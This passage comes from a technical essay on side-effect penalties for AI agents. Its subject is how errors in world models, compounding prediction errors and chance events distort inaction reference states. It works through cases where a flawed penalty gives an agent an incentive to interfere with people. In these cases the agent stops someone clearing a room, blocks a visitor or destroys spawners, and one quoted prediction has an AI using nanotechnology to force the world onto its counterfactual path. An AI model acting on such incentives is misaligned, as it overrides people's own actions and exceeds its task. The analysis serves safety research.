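The argument assumes that the agent cannot change the number of steps. Suppose instead that the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and let $\beta=10$ and $c=0.2$, so the error adds a penalty of 2 points per step. Going around a vase takes four extra steps. Walking through it breaks it and adds a penalty of 1 point per step (ten times 0.1) for the last three steps before the goal. With a correct model, the detour adds no penalty and breaking the vase adds 3 points, so the agent goes around.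 With the constant error, the detour adds 8 points, so the agent breaks the vase.

Wainwright and Eckersley ran into a related problem in SafeLife. They penalized their agents for departing from the starting state, and trained them in one continuing run where finishing a level led to the next. In levels with random elements, the penalty produced large negative rewards soon after each level began, which discouraged the agents from starting new ones. The penalty also varied in a way that looked random to the agents and obscured the task reward.

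### Errors the agent can reduce

If the agent can reduce the spurious amount, the error gives it an incentive to do so. In the room with ten objects, suppose the agent leaves the vase alone and can stop the person from clearing things away. Because relative reachability counts gains as zero, it is zero under the correct reference whether or not the agent steps in, so the agent has no incentive to interfere.

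With the reference that leaves out the person, the agent is penalized for two missing objects if it lets the person carry on, and not penalized if it stops them. Counting gains as zero no longer protects the person, because the real room can never contain more than the ten objects in the reference. Under a measure that counts gains as impact, the incentive reverses, from a penalty of 0.2 for stopping the person under the correct reference to a penalty of 0.2 for letting them continue under the wrong one.

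Breaking the vase adds 0.1 to the simple measure, or 0.125 to relative reachability, with either reference. The agent therefore has the same reason to be careful with the vase in both cases, and this model would pass a test that only checked whether the agent avoids vases.

The reference state determines how strong the agent's incentive to interfere is. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, the person clears the two objects at step 20, and $\beta$ is 10. With the initial inaction reference, the agent loses 2 points at each of the remaining 80 steps. That totals 160 points, while the whole task in the sushi test was worth 50. With the stepwise reference, the agent loses 2 points only once.

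Wainwright and Eckersley found that in a region containing only spawners (cells that create new life at random), an agent penalized for changes from the starting state would rather destroy the spawners than let them produce new patterns. Agents were less safe around these patterns with the penalty than without it.

A comment on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a LessWrong post, predicts that a powerful AI with such a penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects and force the world onto the path it would have followed without the AI. The AI could avoid the penalty by doing nothing, but only if the predicted reference is correct. If the reference is wrong, even an idle AI incurs a penalty, and it may be able to lower that penalty only by acting.

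This also limits an argument Naiff and Goel make for impact measures. They say that overestimating impact is the safer mistake because it constrains the agent more than necessary and only reduces performance somewhat. That is reasonable if the deviation measure exaggerates the effects of the agent's own actions, but not if the reference state is too intact, because the overestimate then rewards the agent for intervening.

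They also argue that an impact measure only has to be accurate for low-impact states, those below some tolerance $\epsilon$. A wrong reference changes which states count as low-impact. With $\epsilon=0.15$ and the correct reference, an idle agent in the room has an impact of 0. If the reference leaves out the person, the same idle agent has an impact of 0.2. To get back under the limit, it has to make sure the person leaves at least one of the two objects uncleared.

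### A model that predicts no change

The simplest bad model predicts that a no-op leaves everything as it is. Every predicted reference state in the episode is then $s_0$, which the designer could have stored at the beginning instead of running a simulation at every step. The initial inaction reference therefore becomes the starting-state reference and creates the same incentive to interfere.

With the stepwise reference, the same model predicts $\hat{s}'_t=s_{t-1}$, so the agent is penalized for everything that changed during the last step, whether or not it caused the change. Each change is penalized only once, but the agent still has an incentive to prevent it. Rollouts make no difference, because the model predicts no change in either simulated future.

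In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues used this model only for states where the agent had never tried the no-op. A simulated run that reaches such a state stays there, because each later step starts from that same state. A single state where the no-op is untried can therefore freeze the reference until the agent tries the no-op there.

This did not happen often enough to matter in the tests. With the inaction reference, an agent that used a small neural network to estimate the values of future tasks interfered 0.05 times per episode in the sushi test, compared with 0.64 times without the reference. The agent with exact values approximated the reference in the same way and never interfered, so the remaining 0.05 probably comes from the network's value estimates rather than the reference.

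### Comparing two simulations

All these examples compare an observed state with a simulated one. The agent can instead simulate both futures, one with its action and one without, and compare them. A planner has to do this anyway. If the model leaves the person out of both simulations, the two cleared objects appear in both, and the only difference is the vase.

Suppose the penalty depends on one number, such as how many objects are in the room. Let the model's errors in that number be $e$ in the simulation with the action and $e'$ in the simulation without it. If both have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the standard formula for the variance of a difference gives

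$$\mathrm{Var}(e-e')=\sigma^2+\sigma^2-2\rho\sigma^2=2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Comparing an observed state with a simulated one leaves an error variance of $\sigma^2$. Comparing two simulations gives a lower variance only if the correlation $\rho$ between their errors is above one half. The variance is $0.2\sigma^2$ at $\rho=0.9$, but $2\sigma^2$ if the errors are uncorrelated. A constant error that appears in both simulations cancels.

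An idle agent also receives no penalty under this comparison, however bad the model is, because both simulations are the same (as long as they use the same random draws). *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* describes a penalty with this property. It depends on the difference $Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\emptyset)$, where $Q_i$ is a value that the agent learns from imagined situations and $\emptyset$ is inaction. An error that raises both values by the same amount cancels out.

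As Naiff and Goel present it, Turner and colleagues' method divides the total change in attainable utility by the total value of inaction. The division also cancels any error that multiplies every value by the same factor.

*The mathematics of reduced impact* applies the same idea to probabilities. Suppose switching on an AI would change where a hurricane strikes, but nobody can predict where it would strike with the AI on or off. Estimating the difference between the two worlds directly gives a large result. The post proposes estimating the probability of each outcome with the AI on, then with the AI off, and then subtracting. A forecaster who cannot predict either location gives each coast the same chance of being hit whether the AI is on or off, so the difference is zero.

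### When the errors do not cancel

The drawback of simulating both futures is that the agent no longer uses what it has seen happen. The table below shows the share of objects lost under each comparison in the earlier room example, where the person clears two objects and the agent breaks the vase.

| Error in the model | Observed against simulated | Simulated against simulated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
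| Leaves out the person | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The vase falls without the agent | 0 | 0 |
| The vase survives the agent's knock | 0.1 | 0 |

If the model wrongly predicts that the vase will survive a knock, the vase is whole in both simulations and an agent that compares them receives no penalty. An agent that compares the observed room with a simulated one is penalized, because the observed vase is broken. Using the observed room makes it possible to detect harm that the model did not predict, while using a second simulation removes errors about events that the agent had nothing to do with. A designer who wants both benefits would have to compute both comparisons.

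Whether the errors cancel also depends on the deviation measure. They cancel exactly when the measure is the share of objects lost, because each object counts the same whatever else is in the room. Under relative reachability, leaving the person out of both simulations gives nine objects with the action and ten without it. The agent no longer gains by stopping the person, but its penalty for the vase is $(1{,}024-512)/1{,}024 = 0.5$, four times the correct 0.125.

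The errors also have to be similar in the two simulations, and often they will not be. If the agent leaves a box in a doorway and the person trips over it, a model that omits the person predicts no harm in either future. A model trained on the agent's experience may be accurate for actions the agent often takes but poor for the no-op, which it seldom takes, so $\rho$ can be low even for a single step. Over longer simulations, the two futures diverge, and their errors become less similar.

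*Look Back* offers a way to keep some of the cancellation while still using the observation. It uses a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that turns random noise into a prediction. After the agent acts, the method runs the model backwards to find the noise that reproduces what the agent observed. It then runs the model forwards from the same noise with a different action, which for an impact penalty would be the no-op.

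The paper proves that if the model's only fault is a wrong probability distribution for the noise, the fault cancels and the alternative outcome is exact. The proof requires the model to be invertible, meaning each outcome corresponds to only one value of the noise.

If the model also makes errors of up to $\varepsilon$ when it turns noise into outcomes, and the backward run misses the observed outcome by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}$, the paper's assumptions imply that the error in the alternative outcome is at most

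$$\varepsilon+\Lambda(\varepsilon+\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}).$$

The constant $\Lambda$ limits how much more sensitive the outcome can be to the noise under one action than under another. With $\Lambda=2$ and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 0.05. The bound also requires the same noise to represent the same outside events under every action. The method has no guarantee if, for example, the same noise represents the person's visit under one action and an empty room under another.

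### Measuring the error with an idle agent

A designer can measure some of these errors directly when the agent does nothing for a whole episode. The observed state $s$ is then the true initial inaction reference $s'$, so the true penalty is zero and any penalty the agent receives is spurious. Because the designer has both $s'$ and $\hat{s}'$, they can also calculate the two terms that bound the error, $d(s';\hat{s}')$ and $d(\hat{s}';s')$. This would reveal both a person missing from the model and a vase that the model wrongly predicts will fall.

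Wainwright and Eckersley report that their measure for SafeLife gives an apparent deviation of about 0.1 even if the agent never touches the randomly changing patterns, because 1,000 sampled states do not capture the average exactly. They note that this error shrinks with the number of samples $n$ as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so lowering it to 0.01 would take 100,000 samples.

A designer who knows the usual error might subtract it from every penalty. This makes the numbers easier to read, but it does not change the agent's incentives. If stopping the person from clearing the room lowered the agent's penalty by 0.2 before the subtraction, it still does afterward.

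For the stepwise reference, the agent has to pause mid-task, because the model's errors involve states that an agent idle from the start would never reach. Pausing is not always safe, as with the car on the winding road.

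## How errors grow as the simulated future gets longer

A world model usually predicts one step at a time. To simulate 50 steps of inaction, the designer gives the model the current state, then feeds each predicted state back in as the next input until the model has predicted 50 steps. From the second step on, the model works from its own output, so a mistake at one step becomes part of the input at every later one. Suppose a person leaves the hall at step 10, and the model predicts that they turn left into the kitchen when they would have turned right into the living room. Even if the model then correctly predicts what someone in a kitchen would do, the reference state will have the wrong things moved. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this buildup of errors the compounding error phenomenon.

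### Two bounds

The simplest bound treats each prediction as either right or wrong. Assume the prediction is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, whatever state it starts from. The simulated state is right after $t$ steps if all $t$ predictions were right, which has a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. So

$$P(\text{wrong state at step } t)\;\le\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\;\le\; t\varepsilon.$$

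With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, the predicted state after 100 steps has up to a 63 per cent chance of being wrong. In an environment with chance events, $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between the model's probability for any set of next states and the true probability, and the bound limits the same kind of gap $t$ steps ahead.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses the looser bound, $t\varepsilon$, to study how long a simulated rollout can usefully be. This bound requires the error to be small on average over the states that occur, not in every state. With an error of 1 per cent per step, it reaches 1 after 100 steps, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

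This way of counting makes a cup that is one millimetre out of place as wrong as a smashed one. Asadi and colleagues measure error as a distance instead. Assume each prediction lands within a distance $\delta$ of the truth, and that the dynamics are *Lipschitz* with constant $K$, meaning that two states a distance $x$ apart are at most $Kx$ apart one step later. Each step then stretches the old error $e_{t-1}$ by at most $K$ and adds a new error of at most $\delta$:

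$$e_t\le K e_{t-1}+\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_t\le\delta\,(1+K+\dots+K^{t-1})=\delta\,\frac{K^t-1}{K-1}.$$

If $K=1$, the sum is simply $t\delta$. The table gives the bound as a multiple of the one-step error.

| $K$ | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | just under 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 | about 138,000 |

A cooling room has a constant below 1, because a wrong starting temperature matters less as the room approaches the temperature outside. Colliding billiard balls have a constant above 1, because a small error in the angle of the first collision sends the later ones far off course. (Chaotic environments are the extreme case, which the next section takes up.)

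Asadi and colleagues prove that $K$ can be the smaller of the model's constant and the real environment's. A smooth model therefore gives a good bound if its one-step error is small everywhere. That is hard to achieve where the real dynamics change abruptly, as they do at the edge of a table. The bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so no general argument could improve on it.

The theorem applies to a fixed sequence of actions, such as a run of no-ops. A no-op may also have a smaller constant than other actions. In a gridworld with obstacles, Asadi and colleagues give the moves a constant of 2, because a wall can stop an agent on one square while an agent on the neighbouring square moves on. A no-op that leaves everything in place has a constant of 1.

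### The initial reference drifts and the stepwise one restarts

The initial inaction reference at step $t$ takes $t$ successive predictions, while the stepwise reference takes one. Rolling out both branches for $H$ steps raises the stepwise number of predictions to $2H+1$. For an episode of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent per prediction, the first bound limits the expected number of steps at which the agent's penalty depends on a wrong prediction.

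| Reference state | Predictions behind step $t$ | Affected steps, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction | $t$ | 368 |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise, $H=50$ | 101 | 96 |
| Stepwise, $H=460$ | 921 | 602 |

In the initial version, a person whom the model sent to the wrong room at step 10 may still be there at step 1,000. As long as the probabilities of error are small, the number of affected steps grows with the square of the episode length, because a longer episode has more steps and, on average, a worse reference at each step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this growth a major issue for learned models in general.

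The stepwise reference restarts from an observed state every time the agent acts, so an error at one step doesn't affect the next reference. Janner and colleagues use the same technique. Their agent runs many short simulations from states it has actually visited, instead of a few long ones from the start of the task.

Discounting reduces the effect of the errors in the last row of the table, which looks worse than the initial reference, because most of them come late in the rollout. At $\gamma=0.99$, steps where either branch has gone wrong carry at most 17 per cent of the total weight, however long the rollout is. Some of these errors also cancel if they occur in both branches.

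The distance bound has a discounted form too. If the quantity being averaged changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, a second theorem by Asadi and colleagues implies that its average over a rollout from an observed state is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma K}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ and $K=1$, this comes to 99 times the one-step error. If $K$ is about 1.0101 or more, the sum diverges and gives no bound for rollouts of unlimited length. Even when the sum is finite, it is optimistic for a penalty on broken vases, because whether the agent can still save a vase changes abruptly when the vase goes over the edge.

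*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several ways to reduce compounding and concludes that none eliminates it. One is to periodically correct the simulation against observed evidence. This isn't possible for the initial inaction reference once the agent has acted, because every later observation is of a world the agent has changed. A designer could still copy over the parts that the agent can't have affected, such as the time on the clock. But doing this for everything in the room would require knowing what the agent has affected, which is what the penalty is supposed to measure.

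### Why inaction is hard to learn

Both bounds assume the same one-step error throughout the simulation, but with a learned model of inaction, that error will often rise as the simulation goes on.

Recordings of people driving contain many single steps without steering, because drivers often hold the wheel still for a moment. If a driver lets go of the wheel, the car crosses the lane marking at an angle after a few seconds and soon ends up in a ditch. Real drivers correct the steering long before that, so hardly any such states are recorded, and a model trained on the recordings has to extrapolate. If the model's error rate stayed at 0.1 per cent per step, the chance of a wrong state after 50 steps would be at most 4.9 per cent. If the rate started at 0.1 per cent and rose by 0.1 percentage points with each step, the chance would be at most 73 per cent.

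Random exploration doesn't fill this gap. With five actions including the no-op, an agent that acts at random does nothing for ten steps in a row about once in ten million attempts. In a fully observed environment, the model can learn the effect of a single no-op and chain these one-step predictions together, but only if the agent has tried the no-op in the states that long inaction leads to. For example, an agent that leaves its starting square by the door in every episode never learns what the room looks like after a robot has stayed there for an hour.

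In Janner and colleagues' theory, a model's accuracy on the agent's own data guarantees little about its accuracy under a different policy. If a model has error $\varepsilon_m$ under the policy that collected its data, they approximate its error under a new policy as $\varepsilon_m+2\varepsilon_\pi$, where $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities. If the agent picks the no-op one time in five and the new policy always picks it, $\varepsilon_\pi$ is 0.8. The formula then gives more than 1.6, which doesn't limit the error because a probability can't exceed 1.

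They also found that this was too pessimistic. When they measured a trained model's error on new policies, it rose as the policies moved away from the original one, but more slowly when the model had more training data. However, the new policies were later stages of the same training run, and a policy of permanent inaction is much further from the original policy.

*Action Forcing* (Sundar, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of inaction. Sundar and colleagues gave several video world models 32 scenes filmed by small rovers in cities and told each model to continue the scene for six seconds without moving the camera. Most of the models followed familiar directions but had trouble reversing or staying still. Their own model reversed and stayed still consistently. The test only covers the camera, so a model that passed it could still be wrong about what the pedestrians do.

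Sundar and colleagues also had to work out which input means "do nothing". They derive their action space from motion in the footage, and an input of zero stands for the average motion. To get a true no-op, they encode a scene in which no pixel moves, which gives a forward–backward value of −0.0234 on a scale from −1 to 1. This correction is small but could be much larger for footage in which the camera nearly always moves forward.

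Language models that simulate text environments seem to have a related weakness. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such models, reports on a 2024 benchmark in which strong models had particular difficulty simulating changes driven by the environment, which are the only changes in an inaction rollout. Those models are now old, but they had difficulty because their training data mostly described the results of actions, and this may well be true of newer models too.

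A model can also fail to respond to the action at all. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test that changed the future actions and checked whether the predictions changed accordingly. Only the paper's own model showed a statistically significant response, while the other models showed no response or one in the wrong direction. If a model predicts much the same future with and without the agent's action, its inaction rollout may look plausible but be useless for estimating the action's effect.

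In some environments, the results of inaction are easy to predict because the world settles down when nobody disturbs it. *SmallWorlds* (2025), a benchmark of isolated physical environments, includes a test in which an object spins for a while. The models' prediction error in this test fell as the horizon grew, probably because the object comes to rest and then stays where it is. The same would probably be true of a room containing only a few vases, but not of a room with people in it.

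### What measurements show

In environments with few rules, models can now predict a single step very accurately. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that open-source language models trained on records of ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, predicted the next state correctly 99 per cent of the time. For SciWorld, a text game about science experiments, the figure was 98 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without such training, reached 73 per cent on SciWorld after seeing three examples.

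If these rates held at every step and no error was later corrected, the chance of a wrong state after 50 steps would be 40 per cent for ALFWorld and 64 per cent for SciWorld. At 73 per cent accuracy, the chance would already be 79 per cent after five steps. The real figures could be lower, since some errors concern details that later steps don't depend on. They could be higher under inaction, because the tests follow agents that are playing the game.

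Direct measurements over longer horizons disagree widely. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, tested a small 18-million-parameter model in TwoRoom, a two-dimensional environment with a wall and a door. He ran the model forward under recorded actions and divided its error by that of a baseline that assumes nothing moves. The ratio grew slowly, from 0.066 after 5 environment steps to 0.090 after 25, 0.152 after 50 and 0.189 after 75. The absolute error probably grew faster, because the baseline usually gets worse with time too. The model predicts five environment steps at once, so the 75-step figure comes from only 15 chained predictions.

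A model built like Singh's did much worse in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), which replays 100-step stretches of simulated robot tasks through three models. The models' early predictions were similar in quality, but by step 100 the Singh-type model's were severely corrupted on all three tasks from the LIBERO Long benchmark. The comparison covers only one trajectory per task, judged by eye, but the contrast with TwoRoom suggests that slow error growth in one environment is weak evidence of slow growth in another.

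Error growth also differs between models in the same environment. Of the four models in *SmallWorlds*, MoSim, which predicts each state from the previous one alone, had relatively low error over short horizons, but its error then grew exponentially. The other three degraded less, perhaps because they gradually lose the details of the starting state and rely on general patterns in the dynamics. That would not improve a reference state, because the penalty depends on details of this particular room. *PAN* (2025), which presents a large video world model, describes drift over long simulations as an open challenge for all current architectures, including commercial ones.

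A designer therefore can't choose a model by its one-step error, because the model with the lowest error can still be the worst choice for a long-horizon use. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a TwoRoom model whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The two most accurate versions planned worse than random actions when the goal was far away. Singh traced this failure to the distance measure the planner used rather than to compounding errors, so the result isn't evidence that their long predictions were bad.

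Most of these measurements cover 10 to 20 chained predictions, and nearly all were made while an agent was acting. A parallel copy of a 1,000-step episode would require far more chained predictions.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to collect real data on inaction. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, a single idle episode records the whole initial inaction reference. In other environments, idle episodes give the model examples of the states it will have to predict. The stepwise reference needs data from pausing mid-task, which is not always safe.

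A small amount of data may be enough. Sundar and colleagues found only about 55 minutes of sustained reversing in some 2,000 hours of rover footage. They repeated these clips six times in training, and their model learned to reverse and to combine reversing with steering. Their action space helped because it treats reversing as the opposite of driving forward, which let the model reuse what it had learned from forward motion. A model learning what the rest of the world does while an agent stands idle has no such opposite to learn from.

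A model may also apply what it learns about an action in one place to another place. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) tested a world model in two regions of the game Minecraft where its training data included video but no record of the player's actions. On two measures of image similarity, it scored 76 and 80 per cent as high as a model trained with all the actions. Similarly, a model might learn the effect of the no-op in a few rooms and apply it in rooms where it was trained only on video without action labels. Such video is not inaction data, however, since someone may be acting in it.

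Another option is a default policy that the existing data already cover. For the car on the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road instead of the no-op. This would also keep the simulation close to ordinary driving, where the model is accurate. They note that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

*Short rollouts* have been used the longest. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Janner and colleagues got the best results by increasing the rollout length from 1 step to 15 during training. Their model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these trained the agent less well, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. Designers have less freedom to shorten the rollout for an impact penalty, because the stepwise reference then never counts effects that appear after the rollout ends. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*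 (2024) adapts the length to the model's estimated uncertainty. If a penalty used this method, both branches would have to stop at the same step, or the penalty would count changes caused by the extra time as impact.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) disputes that rollouts must be short. It uses 100 networks instead of the usual handful and applies layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside each network at a fixed scale. With this design, the predicted state can move away from the starting state at most in proportion to the number of steps. This prevents errors from growing exponentially, but a prediction within that limit can still be wrong.

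The designer can also chain fewer predictions together. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) defines a model that takes a sequence of actions and predicts the state after the last one. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), one model predicted the state of a robot scene two seconds ahead in a single step, and another needed up to 16 steps. The first model had the lower error when predicting 1.5 seconds or more ahead.

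Wang and colleagues keep the intermediate states without feeding them back into the model. Their model lists the changes each action causes, and ordinary code applies them to the starting state, so facts that nothing affects are copied exactly. At ten steps, their method scored 12.3 per cent higher than the best competing method on ScienceWorld and 9.3 per cent higher on CEO-Bench, a business simulation. When they inserted a false fact into the state, step-by-step prediction carried it forward, but with their method its effect faded. The format should work well for predicting what happens when the agent does nothing, since most things in a room then stay the same.

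Predicting many steps at once is generally hard because there are so many possible action sequences, $5^{50}$ for five actions and 50 steps. If the default policy is the no-op, there is only one sequence of each length, so the model's only necessary inputs are the starting state and the number of steps.

*Predicting only what the deviation measure uses* removes errors that don't affect the penalty. If the measure counts intact objects, the model doesn't have to predict the light on the wall. A *value-aware* loss applies this idea during training by scoring each prediction error by how much it changes the values computed from the predicted state. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) links this loss to the distance measure in Asadi and colleagues' bound.

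The deviation measure may need training on simulated states as well as real ones. Singh trained a small network to estimate how many steps apart two states are, which is close to what reachability requires. With the less accurate of two world models, the network's average error was 10.4 frames when both states were real and 18.0 when one was simulated. With the more accurate model, the error hardly changed. Training the network on both kinds of state reduced the errors with the weaker model to 7.4 and 8.2 frames. A designer who learns reachability from real states alone would therefore see good test results on real states but get worse estimates for the reference state, which is always simulated.

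## Chance events and the choice between average and same-luck futures

In the cases so far, the reference state was wrong because the model predicted something that would not have happened. But a model can give every event exactly the right probability and still produce a wrong reference state. If a coin lands heads in the real room and tails in the simulated one, the agent is penalized for a difference it did not cause.

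### A visitor who breaks the vase one time in ten

Krakovna and colleagues give an example in an appendix to their 2020 paper. An agent's default policy is to stay in one place in a room. A human walks in and, 10 per cent of the time, knocks over a vase. The designer wants the agent to leave the human alone in those 10 per cent of cases, and not to break the vase in the other 90 per cent.

Suppose the designer has a perfect model and simulates the inaction future with a fresh random draw. The deviation is 1 if the vase is broken in only one of the two worlds, real or simulated, and 0 otherwise. If the agent does nothing, the visitor breaks the vase in exactly one world with probability $2\times0.1\times0.9=0.18$, which is also the expected deviation. If the agent blocks the visitor, the real vase always survives and the simulated one breaks 10 per cent of the time, so the expected deviation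 falls to 0.10 and the agent does better by interfering.

The alternative is a *same-luck counterfactual*, the future in which the agent does nothing and every chance event turns out as it did in reality. If a visitor knocks over the real vase, the visitor knocks over the simulated one too.

| What the agent does | Fresh draw | Same luck |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 | 0 |
| Blocks the visitor | 0.10 | 0.10 |
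| Breaks the vase | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the initial inaction reference, a mismatch lasts for the rest of the episode. If the visitor arrives with 80 steps to go and $\beta$ is 10, blocking gains the agent 64 points on average under a fresh draw but loses it 80 points with the same luck. A deviation measure that counts only losses doesn't remove the problem. Under a fresh draw, the measure is 0.09 for doing nothing and 0 for blocking, whereas with the same luck it is 0 for both.

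The fresh draw rewards the agent for making the room predictable, which doesn't always protect the vase. If the visitor knocked it over 90 per cent of the time, doing nothing would still give an expected penalty of 0.18, but smashing the vase before the visitor arrived would give only 0.10.

Drawing more samples doesn't help either. Over a thousand simulated visits, the vase is whole about 90 per cent of the time, so the real vase differs from the average by 0.1 if it is whole and by 0.9 if it is broken. For an idle agent, the expected difference is $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9$, which is 0.18 again.

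Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare the agent's effects with one specific counterfactual instead of an average over all of them. They suggest refining their definition of interference to hold fixed the environment's random seed, the number from which a simulator generates all its chance events. Their proof that an inaction reference removes interference incentives covers only deterministic environments. Fixing the seed makes a stochastic environment deterministic, so the proof should then apply to each seed separately. But they say it is unclear how to do this outside simulated environments.

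Even in a simulator, reusing the seed may not reproduce the same luck. If the program takes its random numbers from a single sequence, one extra draw caused by the agent's action shifts all the later ones, which changes the visitor's luck. To prevent this, the designer has to assign each random number to a particular event and time.

Fresh luck can also enter through the deviation measure. The auxiliary reward in the 2020 paper depends on how many steps the agent and a reference agent would each need to reach a future goal, and the formula for stochastic environments treats the two numbers as independent:

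$$V(s,s')=\sum_{n}\sum_{n'}P(N(s)=n)\,P(N(s')=n')\,\gamma^{\max(n,n')}.$$

Suppose a goal takes one or three steps with equal probability, and $\gamma=0.9$. A single agent's expected value is $(0.9+0.729)/2$, or about 0.81. If two agents start from the same state but have independent luck, both arrive after one step only a quarter of the time, so the value falls to 0.77. An idle agent would therefore lose reward just because its luck differed from that of the agent it is compared with.

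### Comparing distributions instead of states

In SafeLife, the benchmark built on the Game of Life, Wainwright and Eckersley compare two collections of 1,000 states, one from a run with the agent and one from a run without it, so they don't have to choose a single reference state. For each run, they make a density map by computing the share of sampled states in which each square holds each type of cell.

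They then measure the gap between the maps with the *earth-mover distance*, the least total work needed to rearrange one map into the other. Moving a whole cell across the board costs

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{number of squares moved}}{5}\right),$$

which is 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five and 0.96 for ten. If one map contains more cells in total than the other, each surplus cell costs 1. A pattern that shifts slightly therefore counts for little, and creating a new cell costs about the same as bringing one from far away.

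In the vase example, comparing exact distributions gives the same results as the same-luck column for the agents in the table. The vase is whole in 90 per cent of both the inaction futures and an idle agent's futures, so the deviation is 0. If the agent blocks the visitor, the share rises to 100 per cent and the deviation is 0.10. But the method doesn't distinguish between breakage by the agent and breakage by the visitor. An agent that blocks every visitor and smashes the vase itself one time in ten has a deviation of 0, while the same-luck comparison gives 0.18.

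To compare distributions, the designer also needs the distribution of what could have happened with the agent present, but only one outcome actually happens. Wainwright and Eckersley take all 1,000 states in each collection from successive steps of a single run. This works if the environment is approximately *ergodic*, meaning the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. They think SafeLife easily meets this condition when the agent doesn't intervene. Its patterns either settle into still or repeating forms, or keep dying and regrowing over periods much shorter than 1,000 steps. The small board also limits the rare structures that would otherwise grow forever.

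A room with a vase is not ergodic. Once the vase breaks, it stays broken, so the vase is either whole in all 1,000 successive states from one run or broken in all of them. If the agent's run and the inaction run differ by chance, the deviation is 1, so the expected deviation for an idle agent is again 0.18. The shortcut fails for irreversible chance events, which are among the events that side-effect penalties most need to handle correctly. Many separate runs with the agent would solve this, but the designer could get them only from a simulator.

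Even where ergodicity holds, the sampling error described earlier is roughly 10 per cent of the average number of randomly changing cells. With 200 such cells, an agent that did nothing would score a deviation of about 20, and noise of that size could hide the destruction of a stable block of four cells of the same type. SafeLife computes the distance separately for each type, so noise among yellow cells doesn't hide damage to green ones. In deterministic levels the noise is zero.

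### Why chaos makes a single predicted state meaningless

In a chaotic environment, a tiny difference between two states grows until the states have nothing specific in common. If an error doubles at every step, an initial error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself after 20 steps. Halving the initial error delays this by only one step.

A world without chance events can still be chaotic. The Game of Life has fixed rules, so the inaction state at any later time is well defined if the designer knows the starting state exactly. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that with any uncertainty about the start, the later state could take many widely different forms. The particular cells in one simulated state therefore carry almost no information about which cells inaction would have produced.

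Same-luck futures don't solve this problem. Suppose an agent moves one live cell in a chaotic region, and a perfect simulator replays the same episode without that move. After a few hundred steps, nearly every cell in the region may differ, and the agent caused all of these differences. But the region looks much the same on average in both runs, so a penalty for every changed cell would punish this harmless move as heavily as destroying the whole region. The earth-mover distance between density maps stays small in this case. Reachability measures have a further difficulty in stochastic levels. Nearly every state the agent visits there is unique, as Wainwright and Eckersley note, so hardly any reference state would ever occur again.

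Same-luck futures therefore work well for a single irreversible accident, while distributions are better suited to constant change. An ordinary room has both, such as a vase breaking and dust moving around. A designer who wanted to treat these events differently would have to separate them in advance.

### Recovering the luck from what happened

Outside a simulator there is no seed to copy, but the outcome often contains evidence of the luck. A *structural causal model* makes this idea precise by writing the next state as a fixed function of the state, the action and a noise variable:

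$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,u_t).$$

The variable $u_t$ contains everything that chance decides at step $t$. For the visitor, let $u$ be a random number between 0 and 1, and let the visitor knock over the vase if $u<0.1$ and nobody is in the way. The designer then finds the same-luck reference in three steps:

1. Work out from the observed transition which values of $u_t$ could have produced it.
2. Replace the agent's action with the default one.
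3. Apply $f$ again with the same $u_t$.

If the agent did nothing and the vase broke, then $u$ was below 0.1, and the vase breaks in the reference too. If the agent blocked the visitor, the vase survived whatever $u$ was, so the observation leaves $u$ unknown. *Look Back* calls the part of the noise that a transition reveals *visible* and the rest *hidden*. The designer then averages over the values that remain possible:

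$$p(s'\mid o)=\int p(u\mid o)\,\mathbf 1\big[s'=f(s,\varnothing,u)\big]\,du,$$

where $o$ is the observed transition and $\varnothing$ is the no-op. For the blocked visitor this gives a reference in which the vase is broken with probability 0.10. The expected deviation is 0.10, the same as with a known seed, so hidden noise doesn't have to bias the penalty. It does mean that an agent can destroy the evidence of what would have happened.

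The designer can also apply the recovered noise in a different state from the one that produced it. This matters for the initial inaction reference, where the simulated world may have been separate from the real one for hundreds of steps. At each real step, the designer can infer $u_t$ from what the agent observed and use it to advance the simulated world. But as the two worlds diverge, the agent's observations provide less information about the noise the simulation needs. If the agent locked the front door an hour ago, nothing it sees in the hall shows how a visitor would have behaved there.

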